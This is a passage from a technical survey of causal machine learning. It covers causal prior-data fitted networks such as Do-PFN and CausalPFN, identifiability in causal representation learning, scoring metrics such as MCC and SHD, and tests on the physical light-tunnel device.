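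The simulated training data also has to include the kind of intervention whose effects the user wants to predict. Do-PFN's simulator sets one binary treatment at a time, and Robertson and colleagues leave other interventions for future work. So Do-PFN can't directly predict what two drugs would do together, whereas an NCM's user can do this by replacing the networks for both drugs.

### How the priors differ

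CausalPFN, which Balazadeh and colleagues introduced in the same year, has a much narrower prior. Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* that CausalPFN builds its training data from real and synthetic tables, using random columns as the average outcomes with and without treatment. It assigns the treatment with a probability that depends only on the features given to the network. No unmeasured variable affects both the treatment and the outcome, so the effect is identifiable as long as similar cases sometimes get the treatment and sometimes don't.

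| | Do-PFN | CausalPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Source of training data | Random SCMs | Columns from real and synthetic tables |
| Unmeasured common causes | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Quantity predicted | The outcome of a case, noise included | The average outcome for cases of that kind |
| Main risk | The data may not settle the effect | The assumption may be false |

In the earlier example of physicians who prescribed by blood pressure, CausalPFN's assumption holds only if the records include blood pressure. If they don't, the assumption implies that the drug raises survival by 42 percentage points, when it actually lowers survival by 15. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) acknowledge in *Causal Foundation Models*, a tutorial on networks of this kind, that no one can test the assumption in practice.

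### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six types of simulated system, with 100 datasets of each type. It predicted the results of interventions significantly better than random forests, TabPFN and a control network called Dont-PFN. Dont-PFN learned from the same prior but predicted passively observed outcomes, so Do-PFN's advantage over it must come from training on interventions. Do-PFN also did about as well as models that knew the true graph. On another type of system, where the treatment was independent of the features, the ordinary predictors did just as well as Do-PFN, as theory implies.

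These systems used the same three functions as the training data, so the tests don't show how Do-PFN performs on unfamiliar mechanisms. Tests with data on smartphone sales and law school admissions are only a little more informative. Nobody knows the true effects in those datasets, so Robertson and colleagues compared Do-PFN's predictions with those of a causal model that was fitted to an agreed graph and used TabPFN for its mechanisms.

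*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) compares several of these networks with more traditional methods. "Back-door" means the data include the common causes, and "front-door" means they include a variable like M in the drug example. CausalFM is a family of networks with a separate prior for each setting. The scores below are for the default condition. Scores are higher in the harsher conditions, so they are presumably errors, and lower is better.

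| Method | Back-door | Front-door |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.208 | 0.485 |
| CausalFM | 0.233 | 0.551 |
| Do-PFN | 0.360 | 0.368 |
| TabPFN with a doubly robust method | 0.143 | – |
| Neural network with the front-door formula | – | 0.227 |

A doubly robust method combines a model of the outcome with a model of who gets the treatment. TabPFN was not trained on interventions, but with this method it had the best back-door score. Its lead over CausalPFN is about the size of the reported margins. The network with the right formula has a clearer lead in the front-door setting. Knowing which setting applies seems to help more than training a network on simulated interventions. CausalPFN's poor front-door score is expected, since its prior excludes unmeasured common causes.

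### Learning from both outcomes of the same case

A simulator, unlike a real trial, can compute the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment. Do-PFN and CausalPFN learn from only one outcome per case, but Danisman and colleagues train networks to predict both outcomes together, which they call joint learning.

The main benefit concerns how much the effect varies between individuals. Among similar patients, let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of the outcome with and without treatment, and let ρ be the correlation between a patient's two outcomes. The variance of the individual effect is

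σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

If both standard deviations are 1 and ρ is 0.9, the variance of the difference between the two outcomes is 0.2. A network that treats the outcomes as independent sets ρ to 0 and gets 2, which is ten times too large. Learning the outcomes jointly can also make training more efficient. When ρ is positive, some of the noise cancels in the difference, so the average effect is easier to learn.

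Danisman and colleagues applied joint learning to existing causal PFNs and tested them on synthetic, partly synthetic and real benchmarks. They report significant improvements in both the estimates and the stated uncertainty in most settings, even though the jointly trained models used a coarser grid of possible outcomes. Predicting a pair requires a two-dimensional grid, so they used, for example, 32 points per dimension instead of 1,024 to keep the amount of computation similar.

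Even a perfect randomised trial doesn't determine ρ. The two SCMs for the earlier coin-flip trial fit the data equally well, but ρ is 1 in one and −1 in the other, so which one the network favours depends on its prior. This matters less for predicting average effects, which don't depend on ρ. For those, joint learning only makes training more efficient, and Danisman and colleagues expect that advantage to disappear with unlimited training data and a large enough network.

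### When the answer comes from the prior

Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025) make the main objection to Do-PFN in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. If the data can't determine the effect of an intervention, Do-PFN's estimate may never approach the true effect, however large the dataset.

For the data in which X and Y match 90% of the time, the probability that Y = 1 under do(X = 1) is 0.9 if X causes Y and 0.5 if a common cause explains the whole match. If half of the simulated SCMs that produce such data are of each type, the best prediction is 0.7, which is wrong in both cases. If X causes Y in 90% of them, the best prediction rises to 0.86, even though the user's data are the same.

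Robertson and colleagues reply that Do-PFN's predictions have the right amount of uncertainty. In their simulated case with an unmeasured common cause, the predictions were spread widely, and the intervals contained the true outcome about as often as they should. This is reassuring about the training but guarantees little about any one system. A prediction of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated over an even mix of the two types, since Y is 1 in 70% of all cases, but it is identical to the prediction for a system where the effect is known and Y really is 1 with probability 0.7. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out how the network's uncertainty relates to the formal limits on what data can identify.

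Ma and colleagues' CausalFM addresses the objection by building identifying assumptions into the prior. It has one prior for back-door problems, another for front-door problems and a third for instrumental variables, which affect the treatment but affect the outcome only through it. The user has to choose the setting, which is part of the work that Do-PFN was meant to avoid, and the network then does the estimation. If the user chose correctly, the estimate should approach the truth with enough data. Another model, Use What You Know, is a compromise that takes as input whatever the user knows about which variables affect which and leaves the rest unspecified.

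A third response is to have the network flag doubtful answers. Talupula and Sharma (2026), in *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals*, describe TCPFN, a network for time series such as readings from factory sensors. For each pair of variables, it estimates an effect, the probability that the true effect is zero, and the probability that the effect is identifiable. It then ranks possible causal links by

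|effect| × (1 − probability of no effect) × probability of being identifiable

Talupula and Sharma, of the company ProfitOps, report that the network scored 0.99 at separating zero from non-zero effects, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At finding causal links, it scored 0.96 on a standard industrial benchmark with 52 variables, compared with 1.00 for a method fitted to that dataset. It scored only 0.63 on the 2005 immune cell data, which are not a time series. Its predictions of how an effect changes over time were almost uncorrelated with the true pattern.

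Talupula and Sharma call the reliability signals learned heuristics, not formal guarantees. The identifiability signal is limited because whether an effect is identifiable depends on assumptions about the system as well as on the data. When X and Y match 90% of the time, the same table could come from a system with or without an unmeasured common cause. At best, the network can learn how often tables like this one came from identifiable systems in its simulator, so the warning depends on the prior too. The test with two NCMs doesn't have this problem, but it requires a graph.

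## Recovering causal variables from images and other raw data

The methods described so far need data with a column for each causal variable. A camera records only pixels, but the causal variables might be the positions of a few objects. Similarly, the causal variables behind a sequencing machine's measurements of thousands of genes might be a handful of processes that each involve many genes. Causal variables that nobody measures directly are called latent, and the mixing function maps them to the raw observation. The goal of causal representation learning (CRL) is to learn the latent causal variables, and often their graph, from raw data. Most CRL methods train an encoder, a network that turns each observation into a short list of numbers, and a decoder that turns the list back into the observation.

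### Why passive data can't pick out the variables

Suppose that an image shows a ball whose horizontal position Z₁ and vertical position Z₂ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

A = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2

B = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2

A and B are also independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and they describe the ball's position just as completely. An encoder that outputs A and B therefore fits passive data exactly as well as one that outputs Z₁ and Z₂. Moran and Aragam (2026) show more generally, in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, that for linear mixing, rotating the latent variables by any angle and undoing the rotation in the mixing function leaves the observations unchanged.

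The choice of axes matters once someone intervenes. Setting Z₁ to 2 fixes A + B at 2.83, so A and B are no longer independent. A model that treats A and B as separate causal variables has to represent this one intervention as a coordinated change to two mechanisms. It also has no single variable that a user could change to move the ball sideways.

Passive data can be enough to recover the latent variables if the mixing is linear and the latent variables are independent but not normally distributed. If Z₁ and Z₂ are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, their joint distribution fills a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond with coordinates A and B. An extreme value of A forces B to be close to 0, so A and B are dependent. Independent component analysis uses this kind of dependence to find the right axes.

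Nonlinear mixing removes this clue. An encoder can stretch each evenly spread variable until it is normally distributed, rotate the pair, and squash each result back to an even spread. The outputs are independent and evenly spread, but each mixes Z₁ with Z₂. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that nonlinear mixing always leaves ambiguities of this kind, even when the latent variables are independent. Locatello and colleagues proved a related result in 2019. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) summarises the two results as showing that recovering latent variables without labels is impossible unless one adds further structure.

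Causal relations between the latent variables make the problem harder. In the drug example, the three noise terms determine the dose X, the concentration M and the response Y. A flexible mixing function could take the noise terms as inputs and incorporate the mechanisms. This model would have three unrelated variables and no arrows, but it would fit passive data as well as the true model does.

### What counts as recovery

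Identifiability means that unlimited data of a given kind would fix the answer, up to stated ambiguities. Some ambiguity always remains, because nothing in the pixels says which variable comes first or in what units to measure it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, define component-wise identifiability as

learned variable j = ψⱼ(true variable π(j))

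where π relabels the variables and each ψⱼ is an invertible function of one variable, such as a conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in 2023 that interventions can't do better than this without further assumptions. It is enough for most purposes, because changing one learned variable changes exactly one real variable. The user still has to find out which variable that is, perhaps by looking at decoded images.

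Block identifiability is a weaker guarantee, in which the variables are divided into groups and each learned group is an invertible function of one true group. An encoder might separate a ball's position from its colour but rotate the axes of the position. A user could then change the position and colour together, but could not change the horizontal position alone.

Two other kinds of partial recovery are common. Recovery up to ancestors means a learned variable may include anything upstream of the true one, so in the chain X → M → Y, the learned version of M could be M + 0.5X. Recovery up to surrounding parents allows a variable to mix only with direct causes that also directly affect all of its direct effects. This rules out mixing X into M, because X doesn't directly affect Y. But Y has no effects, so M meets the condition automatically, and the learned version of Y could be Y + 0.5M.

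### Three kinds of extra data

Most work on CRL uses environments that share a mixing function but differ by interventions on the latent variables. Suppose that one environment has a different distribution of Z₁ and the same distribution of Z₂. An encoder with the right axes shows a change in one output, whereas an encoder that outputs A and B shows a change in both. The images in the two environments can show different scenes, because the learner compares only their distributions. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, prove that passive data plus one hard intervention on each latent variable are enough if the mixing is linear, and that two on each are enough for any smooth, invertible mixing function. These interventions draw the target's value at random instead of holding it constant.

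Several views of the same scene can also distinguish Z₁ and Z₂ from A and B. *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning* (Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues, 2023) restates a theorem by Ahuja and colleagues about pairs of images from before and after a small change. If a ball moves 2 units to the right, Z₁ changes by 2 and Z₂ doesn't change, while A and B both change by 1.41. Training the encoder so that each change affects a single output therefore selects the right axes. If the mixing function is invertible and very smooth, and there are at least as many independent changes as latent variables, the encoder recovers every variable up to its label, scale and starting point.

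This theorem makes no assumption about how the latent variables are distributed, but it requires each change to leave the other latent variables unchanged. It would not cover an intervention on the dose that also raised the concentration. Brehmer and colleagues allowed for such downstream effects in 2022. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), their data are pairs of observations from before and after an unknown random intervention, with the same noise in both, and one can recover both the variables and the graph from them. Each pair shows a counterfactual, so such data generally have to come from a simulator, though a video of a robot may approximate them.

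Views can also be simultaneous, as when two cameras film a room from different angles. Each camera's image may depend on only some of the latent variables. An encoder for each camera can learn what the two images have in common, which generally recovers the shared variables as a block, without separating them from each other.

The third source is a time series with actions. In 2022, Lippe and colleagues used sequences in which the learner knows which variables someone intervened on at each step. Li and colleagues describe the usual training condition, in which the encoder's output at each step should match a prediction from the earlier outputs and side information such as the current intervention targets. Suppose a robot sometimes pushes a block and sometimes switches on a lamp. A learned variable that mixed the block's position with the lamp's brightness would respond to both actions, whereas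 the true variables each respond to one. If the robot always did both at once, the record of targets could not separate the two variables. Early results also assumed that variables affect one another only from one step to the next, but later ones drop this assumption if the data are varied enough.

| Extra data | Latent variables | Mixing function | Amount needed | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
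| Environments with interventions | Any SCM without loops and with smooth densities | Linear | One hard intervention per variable, plus passive data | Each variable up to label and scale, and the graph |
| Environments with interventions | The same | Any smooth, invertible function | Two hard interventions per variable, plus passive data | Each variable up to label and an invertible function, and the graph |
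| Pairs from before and after a change | Each change affects one variable only | Invertible and very smooth | One independent change per variable | Each variable up to label, scale and starting point |
| Simultaneous views | Views have some variables in common | Can be nonlinear | At least two overlapping views | Blocks of shared variables |
| Time series with known targets | Effects take at least one step, in early results | Invertible | Enough steps for each variable to have its own pattern of interventions | Variables, or blocks of variables that are always targets together |

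### How sparse changes identify the variables

The method of Varici and colleagues shows in detail how interventions can be informative about variables that nobody has measured. Suppose that X, M and Y in the drug example are latent and that every noise term is normally distributed with variance 1. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of their joint density has one term for each mechanism:

log p = −½(X − 1)² − ½(M − 2X)² − ½(Y − 3M)²

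A hard intervention that draws M from a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 1 replaces the middle term with −½(M − 5)². Subtracting the new log-density from the old one leaves

−½(M − 2X)² + ½(M − 5)²

The terms for X and Y have cancelled, so the difference depends only on M and its direct cause, X. The score is the gradient of the log-density, a list of its slopes with respect to each variable. The score differences for an intervention on each variable in turn are:

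| Intervention | Entry for X | Entry for M | Entry for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw X with mean 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw M with mean 5 | 2M − 4X | 2X − 5 | 0 |
| Draw Y with mean 0 | 0 | 3Y − 9M | 3M |

Each row of the table is non-zero only for the target and its direct causes, so the table contains the whole graph. Varici and colleagues prove that hard interventions produce this pattern in any SCM that meets their smoothness conditions.

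A learner can't compute this table directly, because X, M and Y are latent. But it can estimate the scores of the raw data, and a simple rule converts between the two:

latent score difference = Jᵀ × observed score difference

Here J is the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every observed number with respect to every latent variable. Changing variables also stretches or compresses the density, which adds a term to its logarithm, but that term is the same in every environment and cancels in the difference. The learner can therefore estimate the scores of the raw data once and convert their differences for any candidate encoder. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey, notes that implementations use sliced score matching, which trains a network to estimate scores without computing the density.

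A wrong encoder usually produces extra non-zero entries. Suppose a wrong encoder outputs X, M and Y + X. Its entry for X is the true entry for X minus the true entry for Y. In the last row of the table, this changes the 0 to −3M, which raises the total number of non-zero entries from five to six. The learner searches for the encoder with the fewest non-zero entries among those that allow perfect reconstruction.

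Counting entries can't rule out an encoder that outputs Y + M in place of Y. With this encoder, the entry for M in the last row is 3Y − 12M instead of 3Y − 9M, and nothing else changes, so the total is still five. This is the ambiguity up to surrounding parents. A hard intervention on Y resolves the ambiguity because it makes Y independent of M, while Y + M still depends on M.

For linear mixing, the full procedure is:

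1. Estimate the score difference between the passive data and each environment.
2. Find an environment such that, if one ignores it, the score differences of all the others are zero in some direction. Its target has no effects among the remaining targets. In the table, ignoring the last row leaves only zeros in the column for Y.
3. Set that environment aside and repeat, which puts the variables in order from the last effect to the first cause.
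4. Use the order to work out which variables are upstream of which, and correct the encoder accordingly.
5. If the interventions are hard, correct the encoder again so that each target is independent of its former causes.

With nonlinear mixing, J varies from one observation to the next, and the method needs two hard interventions on each variable. Neither of the new distributions depends on the target's causes, so the causes drop out of the score difference between the two interventions. If one intervention draws M with mean 5 and the other draws it with mean 0, the score difference is (0, 5, 0). *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that searches for the encoder that makes these differences sparsest. The learner doesn't have to know which two environments share a target, because a wrong pairing leaves more non-zero entries.

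Recovery can also fail if an intervention changes only the noise in a variable. Suppose that an intervention on Y only raises the variance of its noise from 1 to 4. The entries for M and Y are then 2.25(Y − 3M) and −0.75(Y − 3M), which are always in the ratio of −3 to 1. Because this ratio is fixed, an encoder that outputs Y − 3M, the noise in Y, instead of Y makes the entry for M zero. It would have fewer non-zero entries than the true encoder, so the learner would choose it and lose the arrow from M to Y. Varici and colleagues assume that no intervention produces such a fixed ratio. Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for soft interventions on linear SCMs, recovery up to ancestors is the best possible in general.

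### From single known targets to general environments

The earliest interventional results restricted the mixing function, the SCM or both. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) relied mainly on polynomial mixing and on interventions that hold one latent variable at a fixed value. In simulations with one intervention per variable, the learned variables correlated almost perfectly with the true ones. On images, accuracy improved with more interventions per variable. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023) introduced the use of scores, using passive data and one environment for each latent variable. In the same year, Buchholz and colleagues allowed any smooth, invertible mixing function but required a linear SCM with normal noise. Von Kügelgen and colleagues then removed the restrictions on both the mixing function and the SCM, but required two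 hard interventions per variable and knowledge of which environments share a target.

Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that latent variables have no names until the learner assigns them. So if each environment has one target, knowing which environments share a target is the same as knowing all the targets. A method that works without this pairing, like that of Varici and colleagues, needs much less information.

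Real interventions also often have several targets and are often soft. Ng and colleagues give the example of RNA interference, which changes a gene's activity without cutting the gene off from its causes. For linear mixing, *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) handles several unknown targets by combining score differences across environments. Suppose one environment changes the mechanisms for X and M, and another makes the same change to X alone. The effects on the log-density add up, so subtracting the second score difference from the first leaves M's contribution. Varici and colleagues use the same additivity to predict unseen combinations of interventions without recovering the latent variables.

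Ng and colleagues allow soft interventions on any number of unknown targets and a nonlinear mixing function. They require additive normal noise and nonlinear causal effects. If Y := f(M) + noise, the log-density includes −½(Y − f(M))², whose second derivative with respect to Y is constant, so every third derivative that involves Y twice is zero. Third derivatives that involve M twice are generally not all zero, because M also appears inside f. The method uses this difference to identify Y as a variable with no effects, then removes it and repeats the search on the remaining variables.

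This approach requires many sufficiently different environments. For a chain of three latent variables, it requires at least 13, compared with 7 when using two hard interventions on each variable plus passive data. Its conditions also concern derivatives of the latent density, which nobody can inspect before recovering the variables.

When both the mixing and the SCM are linear, far fewer environments can be enough. The method in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) needs about as many environments as latent variables, and any mechanisms may change between environments as long as they change enough. The noise must not be normally distributed, but its distribution can differ between environments, as it might if laboratories used different equipment. The algorithm first looks for a combination of the raw measurements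 that, in every environment, is independent of what remains after its linear influence is removed. That combination must be a latent variable with no causes. The user has to know the number of latent variables in advance or estimate it separately.

*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) reduces the number of environments further by fixing several variables at once. For any two latent variables, some environment must target the first but not the second, and another must target the second but not the first. Nine environments are enough for 100 variables, because each variable can be targeted in a different set of four environments, and there are 126 such sets. Intervening on one variable at a time would require 100 environments. The learner also needs passive data under two different noise levels.

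| Result | SCM | Mixing function | Interventions | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, normal noise | General | One hard per variable | All variables and the graph |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | General | General | Two hard per variable, known pairs | All variables and the graph |
| Varici and colleagues | General | General | Two hard per variable, unknown pairs | All variables and the graph |
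| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear, normal noise | General | Many environments, soft, unknown targets | The graph, and variables up to surrounding parents |
| Chen and colleagues | Linear, non-normal noise | Linear | One environment per variable, unknown changes | The graph, and variables up to surrounding parents |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Few environments, each fixing several unknown targets | All variables and the graph |

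### Images with interchangeable objects

All the results in that table assume that the mixing function is invertible, meaning that two different settings of the latent variables never produce the same image. Mansouri and colleagues show that this assumption fails for an image of two identical blue balls. If the latent variables are "position of ball 1" and "position of ball 2", swapping their values leaves every pixel the same. An intervention on ball 1 is then not well defined, because nothing in the image distinguishes ball 1 from ball 2.

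Identical objects also make the encoder's task discontinuous. Suppose four identical balls sit at the corners of a square, and the square slowly turns by 90 degrees. Each ball moves to its neighbour's corner, but the last image is identical to the first, so the encoder must give the same output for both. At some point during the turn, the encoder must therefore have abruptly changed which ball it assigns to which output. Ordinary networks compute continuous functions and are bad at such jumps. The jumps also interfere with training on pairs of images, since a small change to one ball can appear to change several.

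Mansouri and colleagues measured how well the true variables were recovered with the mean correlation coefficient, which compares each learned variable with its best-matching true variable and equals 1 for perfect recovery. The method that uses pairs of images scored close to 1 when each ball had its own colour, but when the colours were random it scored at most 1/k for k balls, or 0.25 for four.

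Their solution is to treat the image as a set of objects. A slot-based encoder has several slots, each a list of numbers that describes one part of the image. In slot attention, the design that they adapt, the slots compete for pixels, and a modification pushes each pixel towards a single slot. The method then works as follows:

1. Divide the image into slots.
2. Apply the same small network to every slot to extract the object's properties, such as its position.
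3. For each pair of images from before and after a change, match the slots to find out which object changed.
4. Train the small network so that the change affects only one of that object's properties.

Because every object goes through the same network, moving one ball to the right gives information about the horizontal position of all of them. Four balls with two coordinates each require two kinds of change instead of eight. In general, k objects with the same properties require k times fewer kinds of change.

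This approach recovered the objects' properties well in tests on simple two- and three-dimensional scenes. It assumes that objects occupy separate pixels and that each object's pixels determine its properties, so a ball half hidden behind a box could violate these assumptions. It also relies on the slots finding the right objects. In 2023, Brady et al. and Lachapelle et al. proved that objects can be recovered as blocks of latent variables with certain decoders that build an image by combining a separate contribution from each object.

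### Limited data and noisy measurements

Even when the mixing function is invertible, a theorem that assumes unlimited, noiseless data may be of little use for a laboratory dataset of a few thousand cells. In *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026) list the idealisations behind most existing results, including unlimited data, hard interventions on one variable at a time and synthetic benchmarks. In practice, samples are small, interventions are imprecise, and the data often identify the latent variables only partially.

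Results on sample size have begun to appear, so far for linear mixing. According to Lee and colleagues, the only earlier error bounds came from Acartürk and colleagues in 2024, for interventions on one unknown variable at a time. With n observations, those errors shrink in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as much data. Lee and colleagues prove that the error in their estimate of the mixing function is at most on the order of

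√( r log(pn) / n )

where p is the number of raw measurements and r is the largest number of latent variables that any environment leaves alone. Halving this bound takes only slightly more than four times as much data.

The method uses the fact that a latent variable held constant adds no variation to the data. With three latent variables, if an environment fixes X, the data vary only in the plane spanned by the directions of M and Y. If an environment fixes M, they vary only in the plane spanned by the directions of X and Y. The two planes meet in a line, the direction in which Y affects the measurements. The dimensions of such intersections also show which variables each environment fixed. Once the learner has the latent variables, it can find the graph by comparing the two sets of passive data.

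Recovering the graph exactly requires the weakest arrow to have a coefficient at least on the order of √( d² log(pn) / n ), where d is the number of latent variables. Doubling d, or halving the strength of the weakest arrow, requires roughly four times as much data. The bounds leave out constants, so they show how the requirement grows but not how many cells a particular experiment needs. They also assume noiseless measurements. Noise would add variation in every direction, so the data would no longer lie exactly in a plane.

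Noise does not always make recovery impossible. In classical factor analysis, each measurement is a weighted sum of latent variables plus its own noise. Moran and Aragam describe a method that recovers the weights if every latent variable has at least two anchor features, measurements that depend on it and on no other latent variable. Nobody has to identify these measurements in advance. A psychologist could try to design a questionnaire with anchor questions, but a single pixel is much less likely to depend on only one property of a scene.

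Methods for partial views relax the invertibility requirement in a similar way. No single camera has to capture every latent variable. For example, a ball hidden from one camera may be visible to another. These methods still cannot recover variables that appear in no view.

Garg and colleagues address noise and limited data together. Their latent variables take a few discrete levels. Each level adds a fixed amount to the average answer to each survey question, and the answers vary around that average. Environments can differ by soft interventions on several unknown targets. The method returns many possible models, weighted by how well they fit the data and the prior assumptions. One assumption favours few targets per environment, in line with the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, and another rules out changes to a mechanism that are too small to detect in a finite sample.

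The researchers applied the method to the World Values Survey from 2017 to 2022, with countries as the environments. It found three latent variables, which they interpret as economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism, with arrows from the first two to the third. The variables agree with a widely used map of cultural differences between countries. This match is some evidence that the variables are meaningful, but it doesn't test the arrows, because nobody intervened on economic hardship and observed the result. In a more controlled test, a language model generated answers to a survey on American politics under interventions that the researchers chose. The method recovered the structure linking partisanship to opinions on trade, regulation, immigration and poverty.

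## Checking that a learned representation is correct and transfers

Identifiability theorems assume conditions that nobody can fully confirm for a real dataset. Researchers therefore test CRL methods on systems whose true causal variables they know, and compare those variables with the ones the encoder learned. Most of these systems are simulations, but a few are computer-controlled physical devices.

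### What the usual scores measure

The most common score for learned variables is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the correlation between every true variable and every learned variable, and ignore the signs.
2. Pair each true variable with a different learned variable, choosing the pairs that give the highest total.
3. Average the correlations of the pairs.

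A perfect encoder has an MCC of 1, but an encoder that separates nothing can still score well above 0. In the earlier ball example, the encoder that rotated the axes by 45 degrees has an MCC of 0.71, because each of its outputs has a correlation of 0.71 with both true positions.

The problem is worse when the true variables cause one another. Suppose that X, M and Y in the drug example are latent and that every noise term has variance 1. An encoder outputs X + M, M + Y and X + Y, so each output mixes two variables. The correlations are:

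| True variable | X + M | M + Y | X + Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| M | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Y | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best pairing gives a near-perfect MCC of 0.98, but the second output can't be used to intervene on M alone. Raising it by 2 while holding the other two outputs fixed means lowering X by 1 and raising both M and Y by 1. An encoder that output M three times would still score 0.96.

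Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The third pillar of causal analysis?*, criticise MCC for hiding such mixtures. They are right that a high score means little when the true variables are strongly correlated, but they overstate the problem with one example. In it, any linear mixture of two variables supposedly scores 1, but the rotated ball positions are a linear mixture and score only 0.71.

Another common score, R², is the share of the variance in a true variable that a model can predict from the learned ones. It has the same weakness. A learned variable that equals X still predicts 80% of the variance in M, because X causes M.

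The usual score for graphs is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), which counts missing, extra and reversed arrows. Suppose the true graph is X → M → Y, and the learned graph has the arrows M → X, M → Y and X → Y. One arrow is reversed and one is extra, so the SHD is 2. Some researchers count a reversed arrow as one missing and one extra, which makes the SHD 3.

A perfect SHD doesn't show that the variables are right either, so they need a separate check. Yao and colleagues simulated 100 systems with three variables and replaced the first variable with a mixture of the first two. A standard algorithm for linear systems still found the correct graph in 77 of them. This was an extreme case, because the simulated noise was so small that the first two variables were almost copies of each other.

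### The light tunnel

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on a physical device called the light tunnel. It is one of two Causal Chambers, computer-controlled experiments that Gamella and others built to test algorithms. The tunnel is a long box with a light source at one end, a camera, and two polarising filters on rotating frames. Sensors measure the light at several points, the current the light source draws, and the angles of the filters.

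The experimenter sets five inputs, which serve as the true causal variables. They are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights (R, G and B) and the angles of the two filters (θ₁ and θ₂). The filters dim the light by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where β₀ is a small constant for the light that leaks through even when the filters are at right angles. This expression depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the frames create a halo in the image that reveals each angle separately. Different inputs therefore produce different images. A small network trained on 5,000 labelled images recovered the inputs with an R² of 0.976, so the information is in the images and is not hard to extract.

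The tunnel differs from most simulations in its noise. The lights flicker 2,000 times a second, which interferes with the camera, and the sensors add their own errors. The filter angles also change the signal-to-noise ratio, so a model that adds the same noise to every image would be wrong.

To test whether such details mattered, the researchers built a simulated counterpart without noise. It uses physical formulas for the sensor readings and a small neural network for the images. They ran each method on both the real and simulated data, with five random starting points.

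#### The contrastive method

This is the 2023 method of Buchholz and colleagues for linear SCMs with normal noise. The researchers drew the five inputs from such an SCM. They collected 10,000 images without interventions and 10,000 for each of five interventions, which shifted the mean of one input at a time.

On simulated images, the method worked fairly well, with an MCC of 0.89 and an SHD of 2.0. On real images, the MCC fell to 0.29 and the SHD rose to 7.6. The researchers counted reversed arrows twice and kept as many arrows in the learned graph as in the true one, so an SHD of 2.0 means one wrong arrow and 7.6 means an average of 3.8 wrong arrows. Setting the number of arrows this way requires knowing the true graph. On real images, the five starting points also led to very different graphs.

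#### The multiview method

The second method, from 2024, looks for variables that affect more than one view of the same event. The researchers divided the tunnel's outputs into four views:

- The camera image depends on all five inputs.
- The current and the first two pairs of light sensors depend only on the colours.
- The sensor on the first filter measures θ₁.
- The sensor on the second filter measures θ₂.

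The method recovered the colours from the first two views, even though different colour settings can produce similar readings in the second view, which violates one of the method's assumptions. It failed to recover either filter angle from the image and the matching angle sensor, which is surprising because the sensor reading is nearly a copy of the angle. The sensor encoders learned the angles, but the image encoder didn't. The same image encoder reached an R² of 0.993 for the angles when trained with labels, so its design doesn't explain the failure. Results on simulated data were similar.

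#### CITRIS

Lippe and colleagues designed the third method, CITRIS, for time series with known intervention targets. The researchers recorded 100,000 steps. At each step, they did nothing with 30% probability and otherwise set one randomly chosen input to a random value.

CITRIS failed on both the real and the simulated dataset. Each group of learned variables should predict its own input with an R² near 1 and the other inputs with an R² near 0. On real data, the average R² for the matching input was 0.09, and the highest R² for a non-matching input was 0.62. On simulated data, these values were 0.12 and 0.64.

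| Method | Score | Perfect value | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | MCC | 1 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Contrastive | SHD | 0 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| CITRIS | R² with the matching input | 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| CITRIS | Highest R² with another input | 0 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

#### Why the methods failed

Gamella and colleagues conclude that noise in the mixing probably caused the contrastive method to fail. The method has to detect which environment each image came from, and noise makes this harder. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate noise, because images from a small neural network may also be simpler than real ones in other ways.

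The other two failures also occurred without noise, so noise can't be their main cause. Although the researchers had reproduced the original papers' experiments, searched many training settings and consulted the inventors of the first two methods, they could not rule out a poor choice of network or too little data. They found that small choices about preprocessing and training had drastic effects, and that many methods had no public, well-documented code. They think the field's theory is already advanced, and that unreliable implementations are at least as large an obstacle as gaps in the theory.

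The test has two limits. First, a computer drew the inputs from an artificial SCM, so the experiment tests assumptions about the mixing function but not about real causal relations. Second, success on such a simple device doesn't guarantee success on harder problems, although a method that fails here will probably fail on those too.

### Larger benchmarks and doubtful graphs

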